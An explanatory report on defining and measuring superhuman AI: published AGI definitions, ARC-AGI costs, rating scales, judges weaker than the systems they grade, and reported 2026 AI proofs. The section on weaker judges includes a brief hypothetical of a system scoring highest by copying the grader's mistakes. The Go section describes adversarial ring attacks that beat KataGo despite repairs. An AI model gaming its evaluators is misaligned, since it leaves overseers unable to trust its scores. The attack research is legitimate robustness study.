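A 90% rule has its own weakness, because the failed tasks could be concentrated in certain occupations. If 100 occupations had equal numbers of tasks, a system could fail every task in ten of them and still pass 90% overall. It could also reach 90% by passing many trivial tasks, if the testers counted each routine email separately and a six-month project only once.

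### Published definitions side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the closest published wording to the locked-room threshold. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee" on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert in the Institute's survey expected such a system in 2050, assuming it comes this century.

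The 90% rule applies within each occupation, so a system cannot meet the standard if it leaves out a whole profession. The Institute also measures people by their performance in 2025, so the standard will not rise as professionals start to use better AI tools.

This wording could mean outperforming a professional who is at the 90th percentile overall on each task, or exceeding the 90th-percentile score on each task. The first would be easier, because a professional at the 90th percentile overall typically ranks lower on any one part of the job. If performance on the parts is correlated at 0.5, as in the model above, and the job has many parts, that person's typical score on each part is at about the 82nd percentile. A footnote on the same page describes the standard as outperforming top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than either.

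Morris and colleagues also define levels on either side of "Expert". A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Virtuoso" system at least as well as the 99th. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, though it may do better on some. They think "Competent" best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is closer to "Virtuoso". None of these levels limits cost.

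Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems with a well-educated adult rather than using percentiles. They test ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence based on more than a century of test results, and a system qualifies as AGI only if it matches that adult in all ten. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Their standard requires less skill than the locked-room threshold, because a well-educated adult does not have to be in the top tenth at anything. They say they do not mean the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people, and they call their target "human-level" and not "economy-level" AI. But their standard also covers more abilities, because it tests seeing and hearing. Those are worth 20 points, so a text-only system could not score more than 80.

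A percentile also doesn't specify how long the tasks are. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. A system that is excellent at one-hour tasks might not meet this definition.

| Source | Compared with | Level required | Share of tasks | Cost limit |
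|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Expert" level | Adults who have the skill | 90th percentile | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Professionals, as they performed in 2025 | 90th percentile | 90% in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the human cost |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Match or exceed | All ten abilities | None |
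| METR | Experts | Expert level | The vast majority of non-physical work | None |

"Verbal parity" requires beating 95% of English speakers. For specialist tasks, this would be a much weaker requirement than either of the 90th-percentile definitions because most English speakers would score zero, even though the higher percentage makes it look stricter.

Differences like these can change whether a system counts as AGI. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones assessed the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance and failed under definitions based on capability levels, psychological testing, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the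 scoring alone and says that others still need to repeat it.

### What a pass may cost

In December 2024 ARC Prize reported that a preview version of o3 had scored 87.5% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Earlier OpenAI models had done very badly, with GPT-4o scoring 5%.

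To get this result, o3 generated 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, using 5.7 billion tokens on the whole set. OpenAI had not yet set a price, so observers estimated the cost. Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that a cheaper setting had cost $6,677 for a separate set of 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and that the expensive setting used about 172 times as much computing power. Multiplying $17 by 172 gives roughly $2,900 a puzzle, the source of the familiar $3,000 figure. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

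ARC Prize then revised its estimate twice. In March 2025 it recalculated the cost using the prices of another model, o1-pro, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported the new figure. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives $4,560 a puzzle. o3 cost about 600 times as much as a person on the first estimate, 6,000 times on the second and 900 times on the third.

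All three are far above the Forecasting Research Institute's limit, which for these puzzles would be $25. The cheaper setting, with six attempts at each puzzle, scored 75.7% on the hidden set at about $27 a puzzle at the o3-pro price, slightly over the limit. At December 2024 prices, it cost $17 a puzzle on the public set, which would have been within the limit. A cost limit therefore needs to specify a date and a price list, because the same setting can fall on either side of it depending on the prices used.

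Perhaps a definition of ability should not mention money. Morris and colleagues argue that demonstrating a capability should be enough, whether or not anyone uses the system. If a machine found a correct proof that no person could find, but running it cost a million dollars, it would be strange to deny that it had superhuman ability in mathematics.

But a limit on cost also gives both sides similar resources. A time limit doesn't, because a computer can make many attempts at once. With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, o3 still took an average of only 13.8 minutes. For $3,000, ARC Prize could have hired 600 people to work on the same puzzle and submitted their most common answer. A fair comparison with one person working alone needs some limit on the cost of running the machine.

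Cost also affects which version of a system people can use. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the version that had scored 87.5% in ARC Prize's tests. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41% on the ARC-AGI puzzles at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting.

### A repaired definition

The locked-room definition needs a reference population, a share of tasks and a set of conditions. The following version supplies them:

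*A system is superhuman at locked-room tasks if it passes at least 90% of those tasks in every field of work that includes them. It passes a task if its average score over repeated trials is above the 90th percentile of people who do that task for a living. Both sides get the same written material, time limit and ordinary software, the people work without AI models, and the system costs no more than five times as much as a professional.*

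In every field, the system must have S(t) > Q₉₀(t) on at least 90% of the locked-room tasks. The tasks should include long projects in proportion to the time professionals spend on them, so that a system cannot qualify on short tasks alone. For tasks that nobody does for a living, the reference population is adults who practice them regularly. A "trial" is one submitted answer, so a system may generate a thousand drafts and submit one if it stays within the cost limit.

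Two of these choices are open to dispute. Morris and colleagues point out that a fair test of a self-driving car would compare it with a driver whose car has modern safety features, because that is the realistic alternative. By the same logic, an employer would want to compare an AI system with a professional who uses AI. But the threshold would then rise with every new model, and the test would no longer compare the system with human ability. The cost limit of five times comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, and nothing about human ability makes five a better choice than two or twenty. If a system fails only on cost, it seems best to record that it has the ability but is too expensive.

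No human meets this definition of superhuman, because nobody is in the top tenth of lawyers, accountants and translators at once. A system could meet it and still perform worse than the best person in each profession.

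## How far above humans a system could be, and how anyone would tell

A system can beat 90% of the people in every profession and still lose to the best lawyer and the best programmer. Higher standards include beating the best person at each task, beating a large organisation of experts, and performing as well as anything could. Higher standards are usually harder to test for.

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, grades a machine's skill in a single domain against people's. Its upper levels are:

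| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people | Computer chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | The machine always wins | Computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves the machine's play | Computer chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Many times better than people, or winning in ways that experts don't understand | Go in 2017, which showed the first signs |
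| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers in 2007 |

"Superhuman" is much stricter here than in the locked-room definition, under which a system can still lose to one professional in ten. "Efficient" is stricter still. A chess program that always beats people is not efficient if it makes a move that a grandmaster can see is wrong, because the program and the grandmaster together would play better than the program alone.

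The levels don't always come in this order. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a machine that plays it perfectly is optimal without being superhuman. A machine can be far above humans only at tasks where humans fall well short of the best possible performance. Arithmetic is one such task, because a computer can do it billions of times faster than a person. Spelling common words is not, because people already do it almost perfectly.

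### Better than an organisation

A system far above humans at nearly everything is usually called a "superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the term familiar, distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better.

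These forms would help with different tasks. A machine that worked 100 times as fast as a person could do a year's work in under four days. A thousand copies of a model could check a thousand contracts at once, but they might be no help with a proof that depends on a single idea. If a machine's advantage were in quality, people could not make up for it with more time or staff. A locked-room test would not show which kind of advantage a system had, because the scorer sees only the text that comes out before the deadline.

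*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually every task people care about. The comparison is with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably do better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means beating 200,000 person-years of expert work within a year.

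Without the 2010 limit on technology, people could first build a superintelligence and then ask it for the answer, so no machine would ever count as better than people. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that performs just as well alone as with a large group of humans helping. This resembles Arbital's "efficient" level, applied to everything at once. They preferred the 2010 version, partly because the alternative could be much harder to meet.

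They use "AGI" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. A system that only matched experts across a broad range of tasks would fall between their AGI and their ASI. The locked-room threshold also falls between the two, probably much closer to AGI, because outperforming nine out of ten accountants requires far less capability than outperforming 20,000 accountants working together.

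DeepMind's comparison is impractical because it would require paying 20,000 experts to work for a decade as if it were still 2010. The nearest substitute is a problem that a whole research field has already worked on for many years. If a machine solves one, as machines did with several famous mathematical problems in 2026, that gives a comparison with human effort on roughly the right scale. However, it covers only one field, and the researchers who failed may have done worse than a coordinated group would have, because they were competing as well as cooperating.

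### The Legg-Hutter measure

A different approach starts from the best possible performance and works down. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. "Agent" here means anything that receives observations and chooses actions, including a person. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. In words, an agent's intelligence is its performance across all computable tasks added together, with simpler tasks counting for more. Each extra bit of complexity halves a task's weight, so a 10-bit environment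 has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 30-bit environment has a weight of about one in a billion.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward an agent for guessing the simpler pattern too.

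Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight. A crude program that only kept a table of which actions had earned rewards would score higher, because it would gain a little in almost every environment.

No one can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest description of something requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. An approximation can keep improving, but in general nobody can know how close it is to the exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore warned that turning the measure into a practical test would not be straightforward.

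Legg and Hutter show that a theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the measure's maximum score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI can't be built, for the same reason that the score can't be calculated. It also wouldn't always succeed. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who gives the player $10 each time the player says "yes", but who will, without warning, shoot the player for saying it a thirteenth time. Saying "yes" is still the intelligent choice in round 13, because nothing before then suggests otherwise.

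The weights are the most doubtful part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to define the measure. It has a good case, because preferring simple explanations may be a sensible way to learn without being a reason for simple tasks to dominate a test. A full description of the world in which a lawyer negotiates a contract would take an enormous number of bits, so its weight would be practically zero, and a machine could become the best negotiator in history without noticeably changing its score.

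Genewein and colleagues use the measure only as a guide. They point out that it rates a learner starting without experience, so it should be compared to the method that trains a language model, not to the finished model. The measure shows that a scale of ability can be defined without reference to humans and can extend far beyond them, but placing a real system on such a scale takes more ordinary methods.

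### Contests

In a contest, the opponent's play sets the standard, so nobody has to know what the best move is. Chess ratings turn results into a scale. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. Suppose a top chess program has a rating of about 3,700 and the best human player has 2,837. The difference is 863 points, and 10^(−863/400) is about 0.007, so E is about 0.993. The person could expect roughly seven points from 1,000 games, for example by drawing 14 and losing the rest.

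At this distance, we can learn very little about a program's strength from its games against people. In a 100-game match against the same person, a second program rated 337 points higher would score 99.9 points on average, compared with 99.3 for the first, and luck could easily hide that difference. The difference would be much clearer if the two programs played each other, because the stronger one would average about 87 points out of 100. Manheim similarly argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that grandmasters could not necessarily tell from playing a program whether it was slightly better than they were or strongly superhuman.

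The 863-point gap is less certain than the formula implies, because programs get their ratings almost entirely from games against other programs. Few games against humans link the program rating scale to the human one.

Another way to measure the gap is to find the handicap that makes the contest close again. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against the program KataGo with a two-stone head start. The head start was worth about 17 points, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points. He won the third by eleven and a half points, according to a Korean report, 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

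On those terms, the gap between KataGo and the best human seems to be around two stones. The terms favoured Shin, who had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Three games are a small sample, but the result suggests that a program can win almost every even game while its lead is still small enough to measure. Arbital quotes Go masters as saying, in response to DeepMind's AlphaGo, that they had thought they were one or two stones below "God" and now thought it was more like three or four.

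### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Most locked-room tasks have no opponent, but some have answers that are much easier to check than to find, so the checker doesn't need to be as capable as the system. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 may take many attempts, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Similarly, a simple program can check that every line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, even if no person could have found the proof.

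Mathematics is one of the few fields in which people can reliably recognise ability above their own, as they did with the computer-checked proofs of 2026. But a correct answer shows only the minimum a system can do, not how much harder a problem it could have solved, and a test can't rank two systems that both get full marks. Manheim notes that language models have achieved perfect scores in some of the hardest contests for people, where the best human contestants also get perfect scores.

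Real-world outcomes can also serve as a check, if someone waits for them and records them. Manheim's example is a self-driving car, whose accidents anyone can count. But self-driving cars keep to the speed limit, so their safety record does not show whether they could drive safely at twice the speed.

### When the judges are weaker than the system

There may be no contest or quick check that shows how good a legal opinion or a business plan is. Testers then usually ask experts to grade the work, which is reliable only while the experts' judgment is better than the system's.

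Manheim illustrates this with the history of chess. In 1970 grandmasters could have graded programs' moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs roughly correctly. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won, and ten years later the grades would have been meaningless.

Suppose a judge has an answer to every question in a test, 90% of those answers are right, and the judge marks any different answer wrong. A perfect system would score 90%, losing a mark wherever the judge was mistaken. A system that was right 99% of the time would score about 89% if its errors were unrelated to the judge's. A system that copied the judge's answers, including the mistakes, would score 100% while being right only 90% of the time, so anyone choosing by score would pick the least accurate of the three.

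The same thing could happen in medicine. If a system finds a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one, the testers will record a false alarm. They will discover their mistake only if somebody checks a year later whether the patient has a visible tumour. Treatment decisions are even harder to test, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong, and nobody would find out whether it would have worked.

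Human judges can still be useful, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced, as a reader can prefer one novel to another without being able to write either. A system can also explain its reasoning, which may lead a judge to change the mark. But an explanation can be persuasive and wrong, so it helps most when the judge can check each step.

The locked-room threshold is easier to judge than the higher standards. A panel of the best people in a profession should be able to tell whether a piece of work is better than the 90th percentile, because the panel members are above that level themselves. They would have much more trouble telling whether the work was slightly or vastly better than their own. In tasks with no opponent to beat and no quick way to check the result, a system could therefore become strongly superhuman before anyone could show that it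 had.

### The Go programs that lost to strange play

A superhuman Go program can still lose to an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, which seemed to settle whether AI was superhuman at Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, a later program that uses similar methods. The adversary trained by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, and came to win 97% of its games against a version that examined about 4,096 positions before each move.

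The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Its main trick is to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several of the strongest Go programs without a computer's help.

A single rating for each player can't describe these results. By the chess rating formula, a player who scores 97% against KataGo should be rated about 600 points above it. But this adversary loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo.

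Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, and began adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training games in December 2022. The original adversary stopped winning, but a retrained one still won. When the developer added positions from the newer attacks as well, the researchers trained another adversary that won most of its games against the updated program.

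For the next repair, Tseng and colleagues put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and the program learned to defend against it. For the last repair, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was the cause. They then trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

| Repair | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new adversary |
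|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with newer attacks added (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these adversaries used some variety of the ring. People find the varieties similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes this, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

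The repairs did help each program resist the attacks it had already seen. Another new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program when that program examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The test was hard on the programs in one respect, because the adversary could practise without limit against an opponent that never learned from a defeat, whereas a human champion who lost this way would be ready for it next time. But the ability to learn from a defeat is a real advantage that people have over these programs, so the difference is not just a flaw in the experiment.

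KataGo is superhuman in average performance, since it would beat almost any professional in ordinary play. It may be strongly superhuman on Arbital's scale, but it is not efficient, because a decent amateur could spot the danger from the ring when KataGo does not. The locked-room definition also uses an average score, so a test based on it would miss a weakness like this unless the testers looked for it. These weaknesses matter most in tasks with an opponent, such as negotiating by letter or defending a computer network, so a fair test of those tasks should let the opponents study the system beforehand.

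### Pinker's objection that superintelligence is incoherent

Some critics think the idea of a machine far above humans is confused. The psychologist Steven Pinker made one version of this argument in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* when GPT-3 was still a recent model. Pinker compares "superintelligence" with "superpower". Anyone can list Superman's abilities and would recognise them on sight, but no single power explains both flight and X-ray vision. Engineers built aircraft and X-ray machines separately, with different technologies.

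Pinker accepts that IQ measures real differences among people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistician can summarise the pattern in one number. But that number is like a magazine's overall rating for a car. It is useful, but you can't learn from it how engines work, and imagining a higher rating doesn't show that a car could be built to earn it.

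Aaronson replied that an idea is coherent if people could recognise an example of it. People could recognise a perpetual motion machine, so the idea is coherent even though such a machine is physically impossible. The general-purpose computer plays music, sends messages and does accounts, but a nineteenth-century sceptic could have mocked the idea of one device doing all three, since these abilities seem to have nothing in common.

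Pinker answered that people had once confidently predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners too. He said that even driving had proved far harder to automate than expected, and that progress had come from engineering aimed at that one problem. Aaronson thought the disagreement was mostly about how long things would take.

Pinker is right that a high score on a summary measure doesn't guarantee the abilities it summarises, which is a good reason to distrust any argument that simply extrapolates a single measure of "intelligence". His point doesn't make the locked-room definition incoherent, because the definition lists tasks and thresholds without requiring a single mechanism. A hundred unrelated programs behind one text channel could meet it. The claim that each ability needs its own engineering also looks weaker now that one language model can attempt almost any written task.

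### Whether human intelligence is a good standard

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, object to using humans as the standard. They argue that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks that mattered in evolution and only seems general because people can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess by human standards, they say, but bad at it compared with a program that isn't particularly hard to write.

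Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues seem right about this, and their point supports the idea that machines could go far beyond people. If the best human plays chess poorly compared with ordinary computers, the human level is an arbitrary place for ability to stop. The locked-room definition uses humans only as a standard of comparison, so it doesn't depend on their being general. The objection does expose a limit, though. The definition includes only tasks that some people can do well, so a machine gets no credit for abilities that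 nobody has.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns something new. This avoids testing every skill separately, but testers would still have to decide which tasks are useful, and the proposal leaves that open.

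Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists, because a system that divides limited resources among many tasks has less for each. For example, they think it highly unlikely that one system could beat the specialists at both predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry. If they are right, a single model may never be the best at everything, but a system that passed each request to the right specialist could be. They accept that some apparently general models already work this way internally.

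### Jagged profiles and the missing single scale

A different criticism applies to any ranking of minds by intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve many possible goals in many possible environments. They argue that there is no correct way to weigh these goals and environments against each other, so any overall score is partly arbitrary.

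Suppose a system scores 95 in law and 40 in careful counting, while a person scores 60 and 90. With equal weights, the person leads 75 to 67.5. If law counts three times as much, the system leads about 81 to 67.5. Neither weighting is wrong. The system has a jagged profile, and the more jagged a profile is compared with a person's, the more an overall comparison depends on the weights.

The jaggedness is relative, because human abilities would look just as uneven when measured against a machine's, with superb vision and very poor arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" for this reason. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, because their design and history are so different from ours. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions,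 and we don't conclude from this that humans lack intelligence.

A single bizarre failure or brilliant result is therefore weak evidence about a system's general ability. But failures still matter when they affect the work. A system that drafts excellent contracts but occasionally invents a clause may be less useful than a mediocre lawyer who never invents one.

A system can be called superhuman without a single scale for measuring ability. If it beats people at every task, it ranks above them however the tasks are weighted. The repaired locked-room definition comes close to this by requiring a system to beat people at 90% of tasks in every field, but people could still argue about how much the other 10% should count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any system will get that far, and expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human minds and machines work differently. Tests of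 future systems could prove this prediction wrong.

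## What AI systems can do through text in late 2026

In September 2026 a group of AI agents solved a problem about fluids that mathematicians had worked on for roughly 90 years. A month later, OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both results matter for the repaired definition, which requires a system to pass 90% of the locked-room tasks in every field. AI systems have surpassed people by the most in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Comparisons with working professionals are rarer and harder to interpret.

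### Navier-Stokes

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous substance. Engineers use them to design aircraft. Nobody knew whether a fluid whose motion starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

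OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. The fluid starts at rest, then a vortex forms and spirals inward, growing longer, thinner and faster. The fast region shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite. The difficulty was keeping the force smooth, since an infinite force could easily produce an infinite speed. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous, and they have to cancel so precisely that only a smooth force is left.

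OpenAI staff launched the agents on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The agents ran on an unreleased model and could execute code and read a saved copy of the internet. Staff told some groups to prove that solutions always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents also spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and found a blowup. Staff then moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step.

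People also supplied much of the method. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents' proof clearly builds on the work of the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their technique stacks an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions so that the combination blows up. The combined force was not smooth in their own results, and the agents closed that gap.

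Credit for the proof is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's models, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that their work might have reached OpenAI. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the work, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute bears on how much of it the agents found independently.

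In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a blowup with no outside force. Tao (2026) describes the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact one. This was one of the routes experts had expected to work. The pair used AI heavily, and Lean has checked this proof too.

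### A limit on quantum computers

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns how much of its input a computer has to read. A quantum computer can spread a single look over many positions in a string of 0s and 1s, and it may need exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer when the string has a hidden pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a statement about polynomials that, if true, would rule out an exponential reduction in looks for yes-or-no questions about most random strings.

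After T looks, a quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all possible strings. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and by 0 when x₂ is 0, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02.

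The conjecture was that at least one bit has a substantial influence, however many bits there are. If the polynomial has degree d and variance v, the largest influence must be at least some fixed power of v/d. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, substitute its value, and repeat until the polynomial hardly varies. It can then estimate how likely it is that the quantum computer outputs yes, and the number of bits it has read grows only as a power of T.

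PSI (Physical Superintelligence) is a startup whose research system ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. The proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and other mathematicians. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August have since read the proof and written an exposition for experts.

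In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he trusts the proof because Lean checked it and these experts understood it. But he does not know how much of the result came from PSI's own software and how much from the model, and he thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture with some more years of work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, except some simple, well-understood ones. If true, this keeps the number of primes close to a known estimate. The estimate for primes below a trillion is about 37.6 billion, and the hypothesis would mean that the true count is within about 1.1 million of it, or 0.003%.

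When an Anthropic employee first asked Claude to attempt the problem, it failed, but it raised the known lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, the number theorist Alpöge released a full proof produced with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining it.

Checking such a proof took one day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

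1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third check matters because a program can confirm that a proof is valid without showing that it proves the intended theorem.

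Alpöge contributed more than a prompt. By Alpöge's account, the starting point was two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. Alpöge guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and Claude then went much further. Claude made one suggestion, about how many times to repeat a construction called a theta lift, so bold that Alpöge expected it to astonish other mathematicians. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a timeline that begins with a result OpenAI published on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the final stretch took about six weeks. Forecasters had not expected a proof until about 2035.

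Mathematicians are still working out why the proof works. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation based on a simplification and an exposition by two others, but leaves one necessary bound unproved. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador, a neuroscientist and not a mathematician, argues from what mathematicians have worked out so far that the proof seems to have needed only existing kinds of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves. If the comparison is right, the result would still be superhuman, because the definition ignores how a system gets its answers. But it would be a reason to expect similar success mainly where a system can check each step as it goes, as it can in Lean.

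More results followed within days. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. OpenAI also found that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4. The exponent describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices, or tables of numbers, get larger. The school method for multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. For n = 1,000, that is a billion steps, compared with about 5.6 million for an exponent of 9/4, ignoring constant factors.

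### What the proofs count for

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on that proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". This seems right for proving theorems. It is also the closest a machine has come to outperforming a whole research field, although people helped with each proof.

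The proofs count for little under the repaired definition. Every mathematician who had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis had failed, so the 90th-percentile score was zero and any success would exceed it. That makes it useless as a test item, for the same reason that a Finnish contract is useless when given to a random sample of adults. The proofs are still indirect evidence that a system meets the definition, because a system that can solve problems no one else could solve can probably also prove the ordinary lemmas that make up much of a mathematician's work.

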